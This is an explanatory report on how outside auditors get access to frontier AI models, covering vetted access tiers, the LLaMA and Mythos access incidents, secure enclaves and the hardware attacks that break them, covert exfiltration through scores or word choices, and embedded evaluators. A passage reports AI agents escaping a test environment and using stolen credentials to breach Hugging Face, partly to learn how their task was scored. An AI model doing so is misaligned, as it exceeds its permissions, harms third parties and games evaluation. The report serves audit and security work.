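| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
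| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals can apply for Blue, but OpenAI reserves Red for businesses, with a few exceptions. In May, an approved individual could use OpenAI's best general model with fewer refusals. That now requires Red, so a researcher working alone generally has less access than before, although OpenAI had predicted that access would broaden as its checks improved. OpenAI says it is working to make GPT-6 Astra refuse Blue users less often.

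According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber's cyber ability Critical, a level above GPT-5.6-Cyber. This is a reason for caution about access, because anyone who got hold of an approved login would get that ability too.

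### What the checks can catch

Individual applicants must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. They go through a government ID check and "know your customer" checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since October, they have also needed a physical security key. The key holds a secret that never leaves the device and uses it to sign a fresh challenge at each login, so a stolen password is not enough to get in.

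Purpose is harder to check than identity. Applicants describe the work they plan to do and promise to test only systems they own or have permission to test, but someone with a valid passport can still lie about both. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse. OpenAI therefore also monitors approved users and keeps some safeguards on.

For organisations, Daybreak is off by default, and an administrator has to enable it for particular people or projects. Programs identify themselves to the API with a key, which is a string of characters that anyone can copy. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI therefore accepts API requests only from network addresses that the organisation has registered.

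An individual who turns off the extra account security can lose approval. Turning it back on doesn't restore access, and they have to verify their identity again and reapply. An auditor's login could also expire on a fixed date, as the RUSI paper recommends.

The checks can go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed the affected individual accounts from Blue and asked their owners to apply again. In its notice, OpenAI apologised for the error but did not say whether anyone unqualified had passed verification.

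Approved organisations can also extend access to people the developer has never met. OpenAI bans ordinary Daybreak customers from passing access on. But according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), OpenAI's partner programme lets approved security vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in products for their own customers. OpenAI then depends partly on the vendors' controls.

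### LLaMA, 2023

Meta also vetted applicants for LLaMA, which it announced in February 2023. It considered each request individually and approved academics and other researchers under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. Approved researchers received the code and the model in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the largest version takes up about 130 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary portable drive.

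About a week after the announcement, someone on the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the files. Everyone who downloads a file through BitTorrent can pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy that a company can delete. Meta asked websites to take down copies and links, but this did not remove the copies people already had.

Meta could check each recipient's identity and purpose before it sent the files, but afterwards it could not monitor or stop their use. One careless or dishonest recipient was enough to defeat the vetting, and the public still doesn't know who that was.

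Serious harm is hard to trace to the leak. Programmers soon ran the smallest version on laptops, and researchers built new models from LLaMA, including Vicuna, which Zou and colleagues later used to develop their jailbreak suffixes. In July 2023, Meta let almost anyone who accepted its licence download the next version, Llama 2. A similar leak of a model that could write exploits would be much more serious.

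### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. Customers could use the model but did not receive its weights. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic shared the model with 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations.

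Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors' environments, and had found no evidence that its own systems were affected. It did not confirm at the time that outsiders had got in, or say how they might have done so.

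The other details come from Bloomberg, which had an anonymous source, had seen documents, and received screenshots and a live demonstration from the group. The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access, but little evidence of how it had used the model. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* repeats Bloomberg's report that the group used Mythos only for harmless tasks. Tech Brew (2026) noted that the group got access to the model before CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency.

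Some accounts of how the group reached the model focus on the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and others on a lucky guess at the model's web address, but the two are compatible. According to the retelling in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group used the member's access and worked out the address from Anthropic's past practices, which a breach at the AI training company Mercor had exposed. Kyars (2026), writing on a personal blog, adds that the vendor's environment accepted the request as part of the contractor's normal access.

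If that is right, the login was valid and its rightful owner was using it, so the failure was in authorisation, the check on which models a login may open. A secret address can't replace that check, because people can guess it. A hardware key wouldn't have helped either, because the member could have used it willingly. Separate approval for each model, like OpenAI's for GPT-6 Cyber, would have been a better defence if the vendor's environment had enforced it.

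The group got in through a contractor's access, not an auditor's. Several reports suggest that the contractor may have tested models for Anthropic, but doing a developer's testing is different from independently checking its claims. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) cites a report that it wasn't clear which vendor was involved. The case still matters to auditors because their own systems could fail in the same way.

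On 22 April, Jungco described the investigation as ongoing, and a day later Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the group still had access. No outcome seems to have become public since, so it is unclear when Anthropic closed the route or what it found in its logs about the group's activity.

A later report about a different model can be confused with this one. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026) cites an anonymous source who said the White House suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos 5. Nobody has confirmed that, and no public information connects it to the forum.

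David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that the April leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. If each person had a 1 in 2,000 chance of sharing or losing their access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 63 per cent with 2,000 people (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰⁰) and 1 per cent with an audit team of 20. The real odds are unknown, but the calculation suggests that a few auditors add little to the risk when a developer has already given the same model to dozens of large companies. This wouldn't hold if only the auditors had the weights or a version with fewer safeguards.

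### What a developer can take back

| | LLaMA | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Who had approval | Researchers, case by case | About 50 organisations |
| What they received | Weights and code | Use of a hosted model |
| How outsiders got in | Someone published the files | Reportedly, a contractor's access and a guessed address |
| What outsiders could do | Run, retrain and copy the model, and remove any safeguards | Use the model through the vendor's environment |
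| Whether the developer could end it | No | Yes, once it knew |
| What outsiders keep | The whole model | Any output they saved |

An unrelated event in June showed how quickly a developer can switch off a model it hosts, which Meta could not do with LLaMA once the weights had leaked. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, it had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). By 1 July it was restoring access (Zafar, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026).

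The same ability to cut off access can end an honest audit overnight, for reasons unrelated to the auditor. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access, while some early testers, including Cisco, kept access to Mythos Preview.

Cutting off a hosted model also works only after the developer notices a problem, and it can't recover what users have already saved. The forum had access for about two weeks before Bloomberg's report. One contractor's login would probably yield far fewer exchanges than the distillation campaigns did, but a single working exploit could do serious damage long after the login stopped working.

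### Who decides whom to trust

Critics object that if a developer decides who is trustworthy, it can favour friendly researchers and turn away those most likely to embarrass it, without giving a reason. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or give details of the checks behind it. One of OpenAI's criteria is whether an applicant can strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves plenty of room for judgement. A developer can leave out even a government institute, as Anthropic did when it decided not to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI.

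Approved users may not be free to speak either. Representative Josh Gottheimer objected to Anthropic's confidentiality terms because they stopped Mythos partners from sharing information about security flaws with other trusted organisations. His office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* shows that the company responded only after he put pressure on it.

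Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed protecting researchers whom no company had chosen. Testing a model's safeguards often means breaking its terms of use, so researchers who do it risk a lawsuit or a suspended account. Under the proposal, developers would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows their rules for disclosing flaws (a legal safe harbour) or suspend accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). Universities or other independent bodies could approve the researchers in advance, or developers could offer a transparent appeal to anyone they suspended.

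Longpre and colleagues thought companies' own access programmes were a poor substitute for independent research access, partly because the companies choose the participants. But a safe harbour only protects people who use the access the public already has. It doesn't give them log-probabilities, activations or a model that refuses less.

The proposal has had partial success. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. In July 2025, the EU's Code of Practice went further. Its signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who act responsibly. But the promise covers evaluators to whom the signatory has given access,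 under criteria the signatory writes and publishes itself, so it doesn't clearly protect anyone the signatory turned down.

Developers reply that somebody has to distinguish researchers from criminals, which can't be done from prompts alone. A criminal can claim to be acting in good faith, and a developer that promised never to suspend self-declared researchers would have trouble stopping an attack in progress. OpenAI presents its programme as a way to widen access, since without vetting it would have to apply the same strict filters to everyone. Anthropic points out that AISI, the US government and several private organisations helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, in an effort that took thousands of hours.

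These are good reasons to check identities, monitor use and cancel logins, but weaker reasons to let the developer alone decide which qualified auditors may test its model. An independent body could make that decision, as Longpre and colleagues suggested for researchers' accounts. The developer could still suspend a login in an emergency, but would have to justify the suspension to that body afterwards.

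## Secure enclaves and remote interfaces

Vetting can't stop an approved auditor from copying whatever their access exposes, and it doesn't keep the auditor's test questions secret from the developer. A secure enclave could solve both problems by letting the auditor test the model while hiding its weights from the auditor and the test questions from the developer.

### How an enclave audit works

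The processor encrypts an enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops, so the machine's owner should see only scrambled data. The processor also holds a secret signing key, based on numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. It uses this key to sign an attestation, which is a statement of which software the enclave is running. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature.

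The attestation identifies the software by its hash, a short string calculated from the program's files that changes if even one character of the program changes. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, an auditor can compile it and check that its hash matches the one in the attestation. The auditor also sends a random number for the processor to include in the attestation, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.

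Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe an audit built on these functions:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a test. Either can share a mock version of its secret material, such as a fake model or invented questions, for the other to write code against.
2. One of them starts an enclave, usually on a cloud company's computers. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other privilege.
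3. Both request an attestation and check the hashes.
4. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs the model over an encrypted connection. The auditor sends the questions and the scoring code in the same way.
5. Each side reads the other's code and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides agreed should get it, and shuts down.

The approvals matter because an attestation proves only which code ran. If both sides approved a program that copied the weights into the results, the enclave would release the weights. Either side may have trade secrets in its code. Trask and colleagues propose letting that side black out those lines, while software checks that the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network.

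A developer could also cheat by loading a safer model for the audit than the one it sells. To prevent this, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes also hashing the weights and publishing the hash with the audit's result. Customers could then check that the model answering them was the one the auditor tested, provided the developer also ran its public service in an enclave.

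### Three trials

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for sharing sensitive data, ran the 2024 trial with staff from AISI and Anthropic. Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype at Cambridge. In 2026 Google and OpenMined worked with the auditing institute AVERI, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, and MLCommons, which supplied test questions.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
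| Model | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Test | Five rows of a public biology dataset | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Unpublished prompts about harmful content |
| Hardware | AMD processor and one NVIDIA H100 | Amazon's Nitro enclaves, without a GPU | Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 |
| What left the enclave | The result, to the researcher who started the test | One aggregated result per audit | The model's replies, which AVERI's staff graded |
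| Real secrets inside | None | None | Weights and prompts |

The 2024 trial tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. The transfer and the computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the code. At that rate, an auditor who revised the test ten times could need more than four hours of both sides' attention, even for a tiny model and five questions. The 2026 paper still names legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

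The Cambridge prototype was much slower because it had no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, so a 500-word answer would take about six minutes. At the paper's prices, the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU $0.12, so the enclave was about 48 times as expensive. The paper's summary gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that is for a normal processor without the enclave.

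Schnabl and colleagues expected the overhead to fall to perhaps five times with a suitable GPU. The two OpenMined papers cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5 per cent, but neither measured the overhead.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the Gemini trial in August. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial did not protect either side's real secrets, so the Gemini trial was an important step. But "frontier-class" is a generous description of an older, lightweight model, and the paper gives no scores, running times or costs.

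AVERI also had to trust Google more than the design intends. Gemini relies on proprietary code that Google would have had to rewrite before AVERI could inspect all of it, and AVERI agreed to the trial without a full inspection. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get a matching hash, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google owned the model and ran the computers, and its own service checked and signed the attestation, which was the evidence that Google couldn't see the questions.

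The next difficulty is that large models don't fit on one GPU. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each. A model with a trillion weights would need 25 H100s for the weights alone, and the 2024 paper warns that the timing of messages between GPUs could leak information about the model. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes enclaves that already serve the company's most capable Gemini models to users, so large enclaves are possible, although Google doesn't need a second organisation's approval for the code it runs there.

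In the United States, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind.

### Sending the operations to the model

A remote interface leaves the model on the developer's ordinary servers and lets the auditor send it instructions. The best-known example is NNsight, a programming library for studying a model's internals. A researcher writes code as if the model were on their own computer. NNsight records the operations and sends them to a server, which runs them and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded American project, provides servers for this.

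An auditor could, for instance, test whether a refusal direction affects the model's reply without the activations leaving the server. The auditor would ask the server to run the lock-picking prompt up to layer 40, subtract the direction from the activations there, finish the run, and return the reply.

| | Enclave | Remote interface |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer see the test? | No, if the hardware and code are sound | Yes |
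| How does the auditor know what ran? | From the attestation | By trusting the developer |
| What does a change to the test require? | New approval from both sides | Another request |
| What keeps the weights secret? | Encrypted memory and the agreed output | The list of permitted operations |

A remote interface suits exploratory work, where the auditor chooses each question based on the last result. An enclave is better for a fixed test whose questions must stay secret, or for an audit where the developer might cheat, for example by returning the model's answer to a different input.

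The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) serves open-weight models, so it doesn't show that a remote interface can keep weights secret. A developer of closed models would have to block requests to read the weights, and requests for combinations of activations, logits or gradients that would let an auditor calculate the weights.

Developers could combine the two methods by running the interface inside an enclave. Trask and colleagues suggested this in 2024 as a way to hide a model's architecture, which the researcher in their trial could see in full.

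A zero-knowledge proof could make a remote interface more trustworthy without special hardware. The developer would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, then prove that the model with this fingerprint gave a particular answer, without revealing the weights. But the developer would still have to see the question to compute the answer. Schnabl and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude slower than their own. If it were 1,000 times slower, a one-hour test would take about six weeks. Charnock and colleagues also think privacy tools need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale.

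### Attacks on the hardware

In their November paper, Trask and colleagues write that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to break an enclave, and that the company couldn't read the data even by physically inspecting the memory. This is too confident. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) had already reported breaking enclaves with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server and its memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), *Mior* (2026) and *SKYFALL* describe attacks that don't require an interposer.

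| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Control of the server's software, physical access and under $1,000 of equipment | Extracted an Intel server's attestation key; passed NVIDIA's attestation while running an unprotected AI workload |
| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) | Control of the server's software | Extracted the secret behind the attestation key of AMD's Milan processors |
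| DDRop (September 2026) | Control of the server's software, one brief visit and $159 of parts | Read the memory of an Intel enclave; forged an attestation |
| Mior (November 2026) | Control of the server's software and start-up firmware, and a device such as a graphics card | Read and changed the memory of an AMD enclave; forged an attestation |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | Control of the server's software | Recovered a disk-encryption key from an AMD enclave |

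TEE.fail exploits a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains. If an attacker notices that a program's "yes" always becomes 7A and its "no" always becomes C3, they can read the program's answers without the encryption key. Chuang and colleagues similarly matched encrypted values to the numbers that Intel's software looks up as it signs an attestation, and worked out the signing key from a single signature.

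DDRop exploits a different gap. The processor can decrypt the data it reads from memory but can't check whether that data is current. When Intel's firmware sets up a new table of which memory a program may use, it first writes blank entries. The interposer makes the memory discard those writes, so entries the attacker planted earlier stay in place and give the attacker's program access to memory it shouldn't reach. Intel's optional stronger protection stops the attacker from reading someone else's enclave this way, but not from forging an attestation for their own.

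The developer sends the weights after checking the hashes in the attestation, so an attacker who could forge an attestation would receive the whole model at the full speed of the connection.

Manufacturers don't plan to fix all of this. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its enclaves don't defend against such physical attacks. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and ruled out mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* says better hardware is unlikely soon, partly because Intel's earlier consumer enclaves, which encrypted the data differently at each write, were slower.

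AMD treats Mior and Skyfall as flaws to fix. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that AMD lists fixes dated 12 August, but planned to send server makers the platform firmware for Skyfall only in November and for Mior in December. Server owners then have to install it.

The researchers demonstrated these attacks on test machines, and nobody is known to have used one against an audit. Still, the attacks make the choice of host important. AVERI had no physical access to the servers in the Gemini trial, so it couldn't have used an interposer to steal the weights. Google controlled the building and the server software, and the servers used the type of Intel enclave that DDRop breaks, so Google could in principle have read AVERI's questions. Nothing suggests that it did, and Google researchers helped to discover both DDRop and Skyfall.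 But an auditor who wants protection from a developer shouldn't have to use that developer's data centre. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud, which belonged to neither side.

Chuang and colleagues suggest checking where a processor is, or accepting only particular processors in places known to be secure. An ordinary attestation does neither. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. With all seven, an attacker could show the user a genuine server's attestation and divert the data to another machine. The Gemini trial's design also ties an attestation to the connection, so it needs the same test.

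Even when an enclave is housed in a secure building, users still have to trust its manufacturer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several companies' hardware, so that users can choose which attestation to believe. Repeating the audit makes it harder to pass off a false result, but it also makes a leak more likely, because breaking any one of the enclaves can expose the model's weights or the audit questions.

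### What a narrow output protects

If the hardware works, data can leave the enclave only through the agreed output. Suppose the developer limits that output to one megabyte a day, about 170,000 words of English. At that rate, copying out a trillion weights at two bytes each would take about 5,500 years. A 20-token jailbreak suffix is about 100 bytes, so it could be copied out almost immediately.

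| What leaves | Size | Time at one megabyte a day |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights, two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 5,500 years |
| The same weights, compressed to 4 bits each | 500 gigabytes | 1,400 years |
| 16 million exchanges for distillation, at 2,000 bytes each | 32 gigabytes | 88 years |
| Eight billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each | 4 gigabytes | 11 years |
| The last layer of the smallest LLaMA | 262 megabytes | 9 months |
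| A software exploit | 10 kilobytes | 14 minutes |
| A jailbreak suffix | 100 bytes | 9 seconds |

Compression helps a thief, but not nearly enough to steal a trillion weights. It weakens the limit's protection for small models more, since a compressed copy can still be useful. In the Cambridge trial, the compressed Llama scored 51.4 per cent on a knowledge test and the uncompressed version 58.9, though the two set-ups also differed in other ways. The limit also has to cover all of a developer's auditors together, because a hundred colluding accounts with a megabyte each would cut the time needed for the theft from 5,500 years to 55.

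Partial theft is more practical, but a thief gets less from it. A thief can't run a model with only its last layer. A refusal direction could be sent through the channel in under an hour, but it is useless to someone who can't change the activations. The most valuable small items are finished products, such as an exploit that the model wrote with its safeguards off.

The developer could allow only a single score to leave the enclave after each run. A score out of 500 has 501 possible values, so it can carry about nine bits of information. A dishonest auditor could write a scoring program that ignores the model's real performance and encodes part of a secret in each score. Sending a 100-byte jailbreak, which is 800 bits, would take about 90 runs. If the program could return an unrounded 64-bit number, 13 runs would be enough. Checking that hidden code can't reach the network doesn't prevent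 this, because the secret leaves through the approved result. The developer would also have to round the scores, limit the number of runs and insist on reading the scoring code.

Those limits protect only secrets that the auditor doesn't already have. An auditor who wants a jailbreak can write 1,000 candidates at home and bring them to the test. If one of them works, the auditor can test half of them, see whether any succeeded, and repeat with the half that contains it. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to find it. The jailbreak never has to leave the enclave, because the auditor already has a copy. Aggregate results do more to protect jailbreaks that a program discovers inside the enclave, such as suffixes from a gradient search.

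An audit is also weaker if the auditors see only scores. In the Gemini trial, AVERI's staff read the replies and could judge for themselves whether each was harmful. With only a total score, they would have had to trust an automatic grader and couldn't have checked it for mistakes.

A person could instead review everything before it leaves. Reading a megabyte would take about 11 hours at 250 words a minute, so the daily limit would have to be lower. A reviewer would notice pages of weights or a typical suffix from a gradient search, which looks like gibberish. Hidden messages are harder to spot. A program could write "big" for a one and "large" for a zero, and 800 such choices, scattered through a long report, would carry the whole suffix. The reviewer would also see the auditor's questions, or at least the answers, so someone independent of the developer should do the reviewing.

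A limit of one megabyte a day would restrict honest auditors too, especially those who study activations. In a model with 100 layers and 10,000 activations per layer, the activations for one token take up two megabytes at two bytes each, twice the daily limit. The auditor would have to analyse them where the model runs and take away only a summary. A summary is enough for some tests. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors, for instance, worked well on familiar kinds of lie with 256 numbers for each of 100 transcripts, about 51 kilobytes at two bytes per number.

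A limit on output protects the weights far better than it protects the safeguards. The developer and auditor could agree that the enclave will send successful jailbreaks to the developer, which could then block them, and send only the success rate to the auditor. But the developer would learn the auditor's most effective questions, and the auditor would have to replace them before the next test.

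## Evaluators working inside the developer

Embedded evaluators come from outside the developer but have access close to an employee's, and they usually work in the developer's offices. They can look into how the developer's staff use a model, which company systems it can reach, and what happens when it sets off an alarm. An auditor who only tests the model through an enclave or a remote interface cannot see these things.

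In their September paper, Charnock and colleagues recommend having evaluators work inside the developer, mainly to check how it uses AI internally. Developers increasingly have their most capable models write code, run experiments and help train other models. A model that only employees use may never go through the tests that outsiders run before a public release.

### The security argument

Charnock and colleagues argue that giving an evaluator access on site can be safer than giving the same access over the internet. A remote evaluator needs credentials that work from outside, and a thief could use them too. An on-site evaluator can work in a locked room on the developer's computer, with an account that works nowhere else. Such an account would have been of little use to the forum members who reached Claude Mythos Preview from outside Anthropic. The developer can therefore offer on-site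 evaluators activations, fine-tuning or even weights that it would hesitate to expose through an interface.

On-site work also exposes more secrets by accident. A remote evaluator sees only what the interface returns, while someone in the office may overhear a conversation or notice a system unrelated to the assessment. Employees may say things informally that they wouldn't put in a document, including worries they haven't raised with their managers. That helps the audit, but the same conversation could reveal how the company trains its models.

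A developer can limit an enclave's output to a megabyte a day, but it can't limit what an evaluator remembers. Nobody could memorise a model's weights, but an evaluator could remember its hidden width, which is a single number, or a training trick that took a company months to find and might fit in a sentence.

Charnock and colleagues propose controls for each kind of leak, mostly borrowed from other industries.

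| How a secret might get out | Proposed control | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator copies files | Company computers; lawyers check notes before they leave | In patent cases, experts read source code on secured computers and the other side logs every inspection |
| The evaluator opens systems the task doesn't need | Minimum permissions, activity logs, fast removal of access | European Central Bank inspectors get read-only access |
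| The evaluator sees unrelated work | Separate rooms, escorts | Nuclear inspectors keep to agreed points, and the state's representatives may accompany them |
| The evaluator joins a competitor | A waiting period before the new job | Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised |

The last precedent is a poor match because the bank rule is meant to stop examiners from going easy on a future employer, whereas an AI developer wants to keep its methods from a rival. Still, Charnock and colleagues reasonably argue that a tightly bound evaluator could be less of a risk than the developer's own engineers, who may be free to join a competitor directly.

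No embedded evaluator is publicly known to have taken a developer's secrets to a rival. The risk is theoretical so far, but there have been so few embedded evaluators that the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

### A pilot and an investigation

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One of its researchers spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR thought one would be "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which supports the case for having evaluators work on site.

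The exercise contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For that report, developers also let METR test their most capable internal models through an API and read the models' raw reasoning. Evaluators therefore did not need to be on site to get deep access to a model, but being there helped a great deal in testing the systems around it.

The second assessment followed a real attack. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents were seeking information they needed for a task. METR later concluded that one of their main motives was to understand how the task was scored. OpenAI said the incident temporarily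 slowed its model development and caused great cost and delay to its research.

OpenAI brought in METR, which investigated the breach with Redwood Research. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only external investigation. They report that three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. California's safety law didn't require OpenAI to report the breach, because its narrow definition of a critical incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk.

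Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that the investigators used AI agents for much of the analysis, and the agents were often unreliable. Being on site helped when the first set of transcripts proved limited, because the investigators could ask OpenAI's staff how they had compiled it and request a fuller set.

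The most serious restriction was probably that the investigators couldn't query the model. They could read the agents' written reasons, but they couldn't test those reasons by rerunning the model under changed conditions, which AISI did with Mythos 5.

### Pledges and conditions

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down and proposed embedded evaluators to verify that they had. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei promised evaluators at Anthropic the right to publish and access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of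 Microsoft expressed general support.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

1. The developer must not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on the findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
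2. Each developer hosts several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and they may say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the developer's board without a filter. Redaction has a time limit and covers only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Developers don't retaliate with lawsuits, and evaluators have funding that will survive an unwelcome conclusion.
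5. Evaluators get the access of senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

Some signatories work for groups that could be hired under these conditions, including METR and the non-profit lab Transluce, although all signed in a personal capacity. They have an interest in better access, but the limits on business ties would also cost their employers money.

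Charnock and colleagues, two of whom signed the letter, also want assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A developer that refused a request for information would have to give the evaluator a specific reason. The evaluator would tell readers whether any redaction affected the conclusions. A named senior employee would be accountable for the developer's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body and, as the system matured, to a government agency as a last resort.

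To reassure nervous developers, they suggest exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before the findings came out. This could undermine their other suggestions, because a developer would have most reason to withdraw when the findings were bad. Such a clause would be tolerable only if the evaluator could at least announce that the assessment had begun and that the company had ended it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

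On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's summary (2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact there. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) covers what each side has said since.

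Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, and the three say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three deny leaking to the press.

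OpenAI says it found a pattern of misconduct that clearly broke its rules on handling information. According to ABC News, the company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It hasn't published the specific violations, and its comments to Forlini didn't connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

Outsiders can't settle this from public information. Companies often have good reasons not to discuss individual dismissals, and dismissed employees understandably dispute them. Both accounts could also be partly true, since an employee assigned to brief an auditor could break a confidentiality rule while doing so, especially if nobody had defined the limits. Future agreements could list what staff may tell evaluators, so that both sides could check a disputed conversation against the list.

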